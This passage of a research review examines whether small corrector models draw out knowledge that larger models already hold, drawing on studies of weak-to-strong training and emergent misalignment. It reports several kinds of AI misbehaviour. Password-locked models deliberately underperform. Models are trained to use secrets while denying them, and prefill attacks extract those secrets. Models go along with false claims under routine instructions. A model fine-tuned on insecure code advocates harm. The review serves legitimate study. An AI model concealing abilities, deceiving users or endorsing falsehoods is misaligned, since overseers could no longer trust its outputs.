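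The two gains on Llama3-70B-Instruct differ by only 0.1 points, but the test is too small for this to be strong evidence that the correctors are equally effective. If both were tested on the same 700 questions as in the main experiment, the difference is less than one question, and its standard error could be as high as 2.7 points. The larger corrector could therefore have a real advantage of several points that this comparison missed.

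The rival account can also explain equal gains. Llama3-70B-Instruct was one of the annotators, so a corrector couldn't gain any knowledge from its revisions that the same model didn't already have as an upstream model. If GPT-4 and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat had only a little more mathematical knowledge, a corrector of any size had little to add. Llama3-8B-Instruct had much more to gain from all three annotators, and its gains were larger.

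A comparison with Aligner is more favourable to Lou and colleagues. When correcting Llama3-70B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Aligner. If the gain depended only on the corrector's knowledge, the larger model should have done much better. This is good evidence that the loop matters, but it doesn't show that the small corrector contributed nothing, because the large Aligner may have used its knowledge poorly when it had to rewrite whole solutions.

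Fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on whole answers to the same questions didn't help, which also supports the view that correction draws out knowledge the model already has. If a model of that size could easily learn new mathematics from this material, we would expect some improvement. Sentence-by-sentence corrections might still teach more than whole answers, since each one shows exactly where a solution went wrong.

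### The missing solo score

Lou and colleagues report how the upstream models perform alone but give no accuracy for any corrector working alone, so readers can't tell how much of the combined score the corrector could have reached by itself.

The omission matters most when the two models are the same size. Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy was 13.75% in one of the paper's comparisons. If the same baseline applies here, the 8-billion-parameter corrector raised it to about 25%. A model of that size, trained on corrections to 3,504 competition problems, might well reach 25% on its own. Vernikos and colleagues ran this kind of check on LMCor and found that the small model alone accounted for almost the whole gain on restaurant descriptions.

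For Llama3-70B-Instruct, the upstream model must be contributing a great deal, because an 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to reach 50% alone. But this doesn't show which model supplied the extra 3.5 points. The 70-billion-parameter model got about 370 of the 700 questions wrong. Suppose the corrector could solve 13.75% of questions, independently of which ones the larger model could solve. It could then solve about 51 of those 370, twice as many as it needed to produce the gain. In practice the number would be lower, because the two models would tend to fail on the same hard problems, but a corrector that is much weaker overall could still supply a gain this small.

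### Who finishes the answer?

Lou and colleagues also tried a variant of the loop in which the system corrects a set number of sentences, writes the rest of the answer without interruption, and then makes a final correction. On mathematics, the variant did better than the ordinary loop at the same number of rounds. It beat the upstream model's own accuracy after one round, while the ordinary loop needed four or six. With enough rounds, the two methods reached about the same accuracy.

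The paper is unclear about which model writes the rest of the answer. It says the method uses "Stream Aligner to continue generation until the end of the answer", but elsewhere "Stream Aligner" can mean either the corrector or the whole two-model system.

If the upstream model finishes the solution, one corrected sentence is enough for it to do better than it does on its own, as the elicitation account predicts. If the corrector finishes the solution, it wrote nearly all of it and outperformed the upstream model. In that case the corrector is better at math, and latent knowledge isn't needed to explain the gain.

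Two details favour the upstream model. In the conversation test, the variant's helpfulness in round 0 is exactly 0.0, as one would expect if no sentence had been corrected and the judge was comparing two of the upstream model's own answers. But the ordinary loop scores +46.9% in round 0, which an empty answer could hardly score, so the two methods may number their rounds differently. It would also be surprising if an 8-billion-parameter corrector could write better solutions than Llama3-70B-Instruct. The released code should settle the question.

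Even if the upstream model finishes the solution, the first sentence may matter a lot. Lou and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends on getting certain key steps right. The opening sentence of a solution often names the method, so a corrector could supply the decisive idea there and leave the upstream model only routine work. The last correction also gives the corrector a chance to change the final result.

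The variant also helps to explain why helpfulness in conversation falls in the later rounds. Unfinished early answers can't be the whole reason, because the variant's answers are complete at every round and the pattern is similar:

| Round | Ordinary loop | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63.2% | +40.5% |
| 4 | +73.4% | +54.3% |
| 7 | +41.2% | +29.7% |
| 10 | +9.9% | +7.5% |

When the upstream model writes the rest, answers with four corrected sentences are more helpful than answers with ten. Corrections beyond the first few seem to make the answer less helpful.

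### Tests that would separate the two accounts

The simplest test is to run the corrector alone, either by giving it the question with an empty draft or by letting it write each sentence itself. Researchers should then check individual questions, not just overall accuracy. If the loop fixes 50 answers and the corrector alone can solve 45 of them, the corrector probably supplied those 45. If it can solve only five, the other 45 depended on the upstream model, though that model may have contributed only careful arithmetic rather than unstated knowledge.

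The test could also use a corrector that doesn't know the subject. Lou and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter corrector comes closest, because a model that small knows little mathematics. But it learned from the same strong annotators' corrections, so it isn't ignorant enough for this test. A corrector trained only on conversation and then used on mathematics would be a better choice. Fine-tuning the upstream model on invented facts that no corrector has seen would be better still. If such a fact appears in a corrected answer but not in the upstream model's own draft, it almost certainly came from the upstream model.

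Researchers could also limit the corrector to accepting a sentence or deleting it and having the upstream model generate another, so that the corrector supplies no words of its own. In the Moon answer, it could reject the sentence about the Earth's shadow, but the upstream model would have to produce the one about the sunlit half.

### Choosing among the upstream model's own sentences

A system from Xi'an Jiaotong University applies a restriction of this kind. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, use a small model to choose among passages that a larger model proposes. The small model never writes any text. It comes in two versions, one tuned towards human preferences and one not, and the score for a passage is

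score = log(P_tuned(passage) / P_untuned(passage))

If the tuned version gives a passage a probability of 0.02 and the untuned version 0.01, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means tuning made the passage more likely, which the system uses as a sign that people would prefer it.

The larger model picks several likely next tokens and extends each into a short chunk. The two small models score the results, and the search continues from the more promising ones, exploring more where the larger model is uncertain. When the search ends, the system scores the complete answers and returns the best.

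Ding and colleagues also report how the small model does by itself, which makes it possible to run the comparison missing from Stream Aligner. These are average scores from a separate reward model on instruction-following questions, with Llama3.2-1B-Instruct as the guide:

| Larger model | Alone | Guided | The guide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| Tulu2-7B | −0.13 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
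| Llama3-8B | −0.68 | −0.10 | 0.64 |
| Llama2-7B | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0.64 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the combination scored clearly higher than either model alone. The guide couldn't have written answers that good by itself, so the larger model must have contributed something that it doesn't show by default. With the two Llama models, guidance helped, but the guide alone did better than the combination. Readers couldn't have seen this if Ding and colleagues had reported only the gains.

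These scores measure how well an answer follows instructions and how highly a reward model rates it, not whether the guide drew any facts out of the larger model. A guide can also pass on knowledge by choosing among the larger model's outputs, even though it adds no words. If the larger model answers a yes/no question at random, a guide with the correct answer can reject wrong guesses until the right one appears. The final answer is in the larger model's words, but all of the knowledge came from the guide. Limiting a corrector to accepting or rejecting outputs is therefore most informative on open questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

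### Locking a capability behind a password

Researchers can't know for certain what an ordinary model could have said, but they can avoid this problem by building a model with a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this with models of about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong answers without the password, using performance with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

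They also define capability in a way that applies well to correctors. A model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it provides the capability itself. Asking a model to act as a professional French translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. On the rival account, Stream Aligner's corrector provides part of the capability itself, as the dictionary does.

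Fine-tuning easily recovered the locked abilities. On tasks that require long answers, such as writing programs and solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of the performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer conveys little about how the model should behave. Training on demonstrations of one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, in some cases even when they were locked with a different password.

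The quality of the demonstrations mattered, though. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often remained well below their own hidden ability, however many examples they saw. The same could happen with a corrector trained on data from annotators weaker than the upstream model.

Reinforcement learning worked without any demonstrations as long as the locked model sometimes got an answer right. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did much worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reward.

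Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password is a simple switch, while naturally hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways. In a toy experiment, small models that learned the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it later.

None of these experiments used a corrector. Fine-tuning changes the locked model's weights, whereas a corrector can only change what the model reads. But locked models would be a good test for correctors, because each can be compared with the weak model it imitates. Without the password, the two give similar drafts, but only the locked model has hidden ability. A researcher could use the same corrector with both. If it raised the weak model's accuracy from 10% to 18% and the locked model's from 10% to 30%, about eight points of the locked model's gain would probably come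 from the corrector and the other 12 from the hidden ability.

### Secrets planted in advance

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted knowledge instead of locking an ability. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

| Model | Secret | Built on |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold", that the model hints at but never says | Gemma 2 9B |
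| User Gender | Whether the user is male or female | Gemma 2 9B |
| Secret Side Constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as "reply in Polish" | Llama 3.3 70B |

The secret word never appears in the Taboo model's training data, so the model has to work it out from hundreds of conversations full of hints. To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, Cywiński and colleagues gave them tasks that required them, such as choosing between two answers when the right one depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in the prompt, while ordinary models without it performed at or near chance.

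A second language model, always smaller than the one it questioned, then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. For the encoded instructions, Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that couldn't decode them, so it had little chance of working out the secret from the code alone. The corrector tests need the same kind of ignorance.

The auditor did best with prefill attacks, in which the researcher writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. The model often completes the sentence, since the reply already appears to begin a confession. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep secrets may not apply, was also very effective. Methods that examined the model's internal activations also helped, but less.

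Cywiński and colleagues didn't use a trained corrector either, but their prefill attacks resemble Stream Aligner in that the model continues from words it didn't choose. The attacks show that this can be enough to bring out something a model withholds, so Lou and colleagues' mechanism is plausible. However, a corrector's sentence may contain the answer, whereas the prefill "My secret is:" reveals nothing about the secret.

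An auditor can sometimes guess the Taboo word from the hints alone, and a guess about gender is right half the time, so the planted secrets are a limited test. Invented facts with many possible answers would test a corrector more strictly.

### How much ordinary models leave unsaid

A corrector would have little to draw out if ordinary models stated most of what they knew. Gekhman and colleagues give the most careful measurements of the gap between what models know and what they state. Their classifier revealed more factual knowledge than the models' outputs did.

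The researchers used about 1,700 questions about who someone married, who made a product, which label released a record, or who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scored higher. The scores came from the model's output probabilities, from asking the model whether the answer was true, or from the classifier.

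Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Two of the six candidate answers were right and four were wrong, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, asking the model did so in five, and the classifier did so in all eight.

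The classifier was trained on other questions, so it's very unlikely to have learned who makes the bus. It could only read information from Gemma's activations, so this is much less ambiguous evidence of latent knowledge than a corrector's improved answer.

The amount of hidden knowledge varied widely between models. On average, the classifier revealed 57% more than the best external score for Gemma, in relative terms, but only 14% more for Llama-3-8B. Simply asking Llama whether an answer was true brought out much of what its ordinary answers didn't show. The gain from elicitation may therefore depend heavily on the upstream model, and asking the model whether an answer is true may take the least work.

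Gekhman and colleagues also tried to put this knowledge to use by choosing the best of the 1,000 samples. These are average accuracies over the three models:

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer | 21.2% |
| The sample that the classifier scored highest | 23.7% |
| The same, with the right answer added if it was missing | 32.0% |
| A perfect selector, without added answers | 44.3% |

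The classifier improved accuracy by only 2.5 points when it chose among answers the model had produced, but by 10.8 points when the candidates always included the right answer. Much of the hidden knowledge therefore lets the model recognise a right answer but not produce it.

This is a difficulty for the elicitation account. A corrector could propose the right answer, but then the answer would come from the corrector rather than the upstream model. In Stream Aligner, the upstream model only continues from the corrector's sentences and never judges them, so the loop makes no direct use of the model's ability to recognise a right answer.

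The perfect selector more than doubled accuracy without adding any text, which shows how much knowledge can enter through selection. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right answers it found were guesses, so a corrector that knew the subject could get the same effect even if the upstream model didn't know it.

These models all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and were released in 2023 and 2024. Each question also had a short factual answer, while Stream Aligner's evidence for elicitation comes from mathematics, where a flawed answer may lack a method rather than a fact.

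### Knowing but not correcting

More recent models can also fail to mention things they know, for reasons unrelated to recall. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that each contain a false claim. One is for a summary of Einstein's speech accepting the Nobel Prize for relativity, although he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. Eight models corrected between 80% and 99% of the claims when given such requests on their own.

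Chen and colleagues then added routine instructions to the same request. For example, the user might say they are writing a thesis and ask for about 50 words in a particular format, with no extra explanation. The researchers tried up to ten versions of each request and counted the correction as suppressed if the model went along with the claim in any of them. The suppression rate is the share of initially corrected claims whose correction was suppressed.

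| Model | Corrected alone | Suppression rate | Full compliance in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

The other three models had suppression rates of 47.4%, 46.0% and 19.3%. The last column is a better guide to how often a user would meet the problem, because it comes from an experiment that seems to have tried each claim only once with the full set of instructions. Ten attempts make even a rare failure look common. A model that fails 4% of the time has about a 34% chance of failing at least once in ten independent attempts, close to the 31.0% reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

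In that separate experiment, background about the user's task made almost no difference by itself. A length limit raised full compliance by 8.9 points on average, a request for no additional commentary raised it by 10.1, and the full set of instructions raised it by 32.6. Some of these models may have left information out only because they were following instructions, but that information was still latent knowledge.

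Chen and colleagues also argue that the model detects the error internally even when its output doesn't mention it. They compared 134 matched pairs of prompts in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Its activations at the false claim were nearly identical with and without the surrounding instructions, and its uncertainty about the words was highly correlated between the two. But the claim is worded the same in both prompts, so similar activations are to be expected whether or not the model has detected the error. A comparison with true claims of the same form would be a better test. The model does correct the claim when it stands alone, which is better evidence that it has the relevant knowledge.

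They then tried to restore the corrections without retraining. They averaged the difference in activations between prompts that led to correction and those that led to compliance, and added this direction while the model was writing. This raised the correction rate on the 134 suppressed claims from zero to 58.2%, while an explicit instruction to check facts produced a rate of only 20.5%. In a smaller comparison, the correction rate was 50% with the learned direction and 10% with a random one.

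Steering uses the same direction for every request, so the direction can't contain the right fact about Einstein or anyone else. If the steered model states that fact, the model itself supplied it. This kind of elicitation differs from what a trained corrector does when it writes a replacement sentence.

A response could count as a correction if it only refused or said that the claim couldn't be verified, so some of the 58.2% may not contain a correct fact. Every claim in the test was false, so the test doesn't show whether the steered model would also dispute true ones. Steering seems to have harmed other abilities, since the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 77.6% to 61.0%. A second method, which amplified the model's representation of the suspicious words, restored fewer corrections (32.8%), but accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose to 86.7%.

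Chen and colleagues didn't test a trained corrector, but their requests would suit one well. A researcher could keep only the claims for which the upstream model states the right fact when asked directly and the corrector alone does not. If those claims were put back among routine instructions and run through Stream Aligner's loop, any right fact in the output would most likely have come from the upstream model. Adding requests with true claims would show how often the loop disputes correct claims.

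## Experiments that train models on corrected outputs

A corrector normally has to run every time the upstream model answers. Developers who control the upstream model's weights can instead run the corrector once over a large set of drafts, then train the upstream model on the corrected versions. If this works, the model writes the better answers itself and no longer needs the corrector. But the corrector's mistakes also become training data, so the model may learn to repeat them.

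### Edits and labels

Using a small corrector this way is a form of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels, errors included. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the large one had recovered:

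(large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct labels − small model)

With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues argue that the strong model already has most of the knowledge it needs, so the labels only have to bring it out. The strong model may instead learn to imitate its teacher's errors.

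Their teacher labelled each example without seeing the strong model's answer. A corrector starts from that answer and can keep what is good in it. Suppose the strong model gets 80% of questions right and the weak model gets 50%. If the weak model writes the training answers from scratch, half of them are wrong. If it instead corrects the strong model's drafts, fixing 30% of the wrong answers and breaking 5% of the right ones, 82% are right. If it breaks 10% of the right ones, only 78% are right, which is still far better than 50% but worse than the uncorrected drafts.

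Researchers have also tried to improve answers that weak models write from scratch. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) argues that training strong models on such answers is unreliable because the answers are noisy. Its method compares a weak model's word probabilities before and after preference training, and favours words that the training made more likely. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned more from the resulting answers than from a 3-billion-parameter model's ordinary ones. However, the method still produces these answers without using the strong model's own draft.

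### Three ways to train on Aligner's corrections

Ji and colleagues trained models on Aligner's corrections in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only the corrected answers. Reinforcement learning and DPO also used the drafts, treating each correction as preferred to its draft. These are net preference rates for the trained models, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA:

| Model trained | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
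|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Fine-tuning | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Reinforcement learning | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Fine-tuning | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Reinforcement learning | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | Fine-tuning | +8.2% | +61.6% |

Fine-tuning improved helpfulness and harmlessness for every model. For Alpaca-7B, running the corrector, Aligner-7B, on each answer had given +36.5% for helpfulness and +58.9% for harmlessness. Fine-tuning achieved all of the harmlessness gain but less than half of the helpfulness gain.

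Ji and colleagues attribute the losses in helpfulness to reinforcement learning and DPO making the models cautious and uninformative. The 13-billion-parameter results fit this explanation well. Across the two methods and two question sets, larger gains in harmlessness came with worse helpfulness results. Reinforcement learning on BeaverTails had the smallest harmlessness gain (+20.2%) and the best helpfulness result (+46.0%), while DPO on HarmfulQA had the largest harmlessness gain (+79.6%) and the worst helpfulness result (−20.4%).

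Alpaca-7B's results fit less well. On HarmfulQA, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both gave +73.9% for harmlessness, but helpfulness was +19.6% with fine-tuning and −36.1% with reinforcement learning. If the model trained with reinforcement learning was more cautious, it still scored no higher on harmlessness than the fine-tuned one. Ji and colleagues report only fine-tuning for the 70-billion-parameter model, so its results don't help settle the question.

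They also suggest that learning in two stages, first a reward model and then the policy, loses information. But DPO, which has no separate reward model, reduced both models' helpfulness more than reinforcement learning did.

Another possible cause is how DPO treats copied text. Its loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the draft and the corrected answer. If the corrector copies the draft's opening word for word, that opening adds the same amount to both and cancels out. DPO therefore learns only from the text from the first change onward, whereas fine-tuning also trains on the copied words. If most of the changes replaced details with refusals, DPO would mainly teach the model to refuse.

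It is also unclear whether the larger models were trained on corrections of their own answers. Ji and colleagues describe the method that way, but in a note to their results they write that Alpaca-7B produced the drafts and Aligner-7B corrected them. If that applies to every row, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models were trained on a weaker model's edited answers, so the corrector could not have preserved anything they had written. Only the Alpaca-7B rows would then test training a model on its own corrected answers, and in those rows the corrector was the same size as the model being trained.

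### Three rounds of correction and training

Developers often repeat preference training, but after the first round the preference data may no longer resemble what the model writes. A reward model trained on such data can reward the wrong qualities, such as length. A corrector can refresh the data by rewriting the current model's answers. Each draft and its correction form a new preference pair.

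Ji and colleagues tested training on corrected outputs with Alpaca2-7B. As a baseline, they ran three rounds of reinforcement learning and DPO on existing preference data. They then trained a corrector on each round's data, used it to rewrite the model's answers, and trained the model on the new pairs. With the corrector, safety improved and helpfulness rose in every round, while the baseline improved only helpfulness and left the answers unsafe.

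This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier table, in which both methods made a model of the same size much less helpful after training on corrected pairs. The base models and the correctors' training data differed, but Ji and colleagues don't establish which difference mattered. Unlike the baseline, the new pairs contained corrected answers and also used the model's latest drafts, so either could have produced the improvement. Having another model rank several fresh answers, without editing them, would have separated these two effects.

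### Training on the effect of a critique

A weak model can also help create training data without writing any of the answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model comment on a strong model's draft, which the strong model revised. They then trained the strong model to behave as if it had read the comment.

For each draft, Jin and colleagues compared the strong model's next-word probabilities with and without the critique in its prompt. Training moved the probabilities without the critique towards those with it. In the Moon answer, a critique such as "check what causes the phases" might raise the probability of "sunlit" from 0.3 to 0.6, and the model would learn to give "sunlit" a higher probability without the critique. They repeated the process with new drafts and critiques as the model changed.

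After training with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. On 121 difficult science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last epoch. Choosing the best epoch by its score on the test questions overstates the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that too much training on weak supervision causes overfitting. This might explain the decline, though the differences are small enough that they could be partly chance.

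Calling the supervision "weak" also understates it, because Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, which required a way to check correctness. They didn't compare their method with training directly on the correct revisions, so the critiques may have added little beyond filtering for correct answers.

Jin and colleagues' tests without training raise a similar doubt. On IFEval, the strong model got at least one of 16 attempts right on 77.8% of prompts without revision and on 90.8% with the weak model's critiques. The figure was still 88.0% when they reused critiques that had led the model to spoil a right answer, where they could find any. Much of the gain may therefore have come from making a second attempt, but they did not test revision without a critique. The critiques mattered more on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert science questions, where the figure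 was 83.8% without revision, 90.4% with the weak model's critiques and 83.3% with the reused ones.

### Correcting harmful training examples

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the experiment that gave the effect its name, a model trained to write insecure code also advocated harming people. The obvious remedy is to delete the harmful examples, but a developer could also correct them.

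*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compares deleting and correcting the same bad training examples. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 bad medical answers and as many ordinary chat examples. Before training, he chose a fixed share of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or had Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a general model prompted for the task, rewrite them as correct answers to the same questions. He trained three models for each condition and asked each model 56 open questions 20 times. The misalignment rate, the share of coherent answers that a judge model rated as clearly misaligned, was 28.5% when the training data was left unchanged.

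| Share of bad answers changed | Misalignment after deletion | Misalignment after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correction clearly beat deletion at 25% and 50%, but at 10% three training runs were too few to rule out chance. Correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points on Gemma 4 12B and by 14.9 points on a dataset of risky financial advice.

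Training every model for the same number of steps favours correction, because after deletion the model went through the remaining examples more than once. With a quarter of the bad answers deleted, it would have trained on a bad answer about 5,900 times, compared with about 5,100 if they were corrected instead. But this can't explain the main result. Deleting half of the bad answers cut the number to about 4,600, yet misalignment was still much higher than after correcting a quarter of them.

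Epifano cites a 2026 study by Engels and Nanda in which replacing the answers to a small set of prompts with another model's answers removed two of three unwanted traits, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect.

### Correction or just good data?

Deletion removes bad examples and puts nothing in their place, so the benefit of correction could come from any good data. Epifano tested this by deleting the same quarter of the bad answers and adding an equal number of other examples:

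| What replaced the deleted answers | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8% |
| Human answers to unrelated questions | 26.3% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 23.1% |
| Rewritten versions of the human answers | 21.8% |
| Corrected answers to the same medical questions | 19.5% |

Training on correct answers to other medical questions gave part of the benefit of correction. Over six training runs, it lowered misalignment by an average of 3.8 points compared with deletion, and correcting the answers to the original questions lowered it by a further 5.1. That further reduction was statistically clear in the first three runs but not in the next three.

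The unrelated questions came from websites about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. Training on human answers to them made almost no difference, but training on a language model's rewrites of those answers lowered misalignment by another 4.5 points. The difference was clear with two of the three judge models. The effect of the training may therefore depend partly on how an AI assistant writes and not only on good content, although the rewrites could also have been more accurate.

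Two tests with 10% of the bad answers varied the corrections themselves. Rewording the answers while keeping the bad advice left misalignment at 29.6%, so new wording alone didn't seem to help. Using the original dataset's correct answers, which GPT-4o had generated together with the bad ones, lowered it to 25.1%, almost the same as the 24.8% for Gemini's corrections. Which model supplies the correct answer therefore seems to matter little, though the test could have missed a difference of two or three points.

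After a model had learned the harmful behaviour, correct answers to other medical questions reduced it about as much as corrections of the original answers. Epifano trained each of the models from the untouched data for another 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. Misalignment fell from 28.5% to 2.4% with corrections of the original answers, 2.5% with correct answers to other medical questions, and 14.9% with ordinary chat. The first two results were close to the original model's 0.6%, which left little room for a difference between them. The harmful behaviour might also return on prompts that resemble the original training data, which Epifano did not test.

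These results favour good data over correction as the explanation, but the original medical answers contained little worth preserving. They were deliberately harmful and were written by a different model from the one being trained. Editing should matter more when the upstream model writes its own draft, the draft is mostly right, and the corrector knows less than the upstream model.

Testing that would require training one copy of the upstream model on a weak corrector's edits and another on answers the same weak model wrote from scratch. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) similarly compares preference pairs that contain minimal revisions with pairs that contain newly written answers. But in that paper the reviser was generally stronger than the model being trained, so the model could learn something new from either kind of answer.
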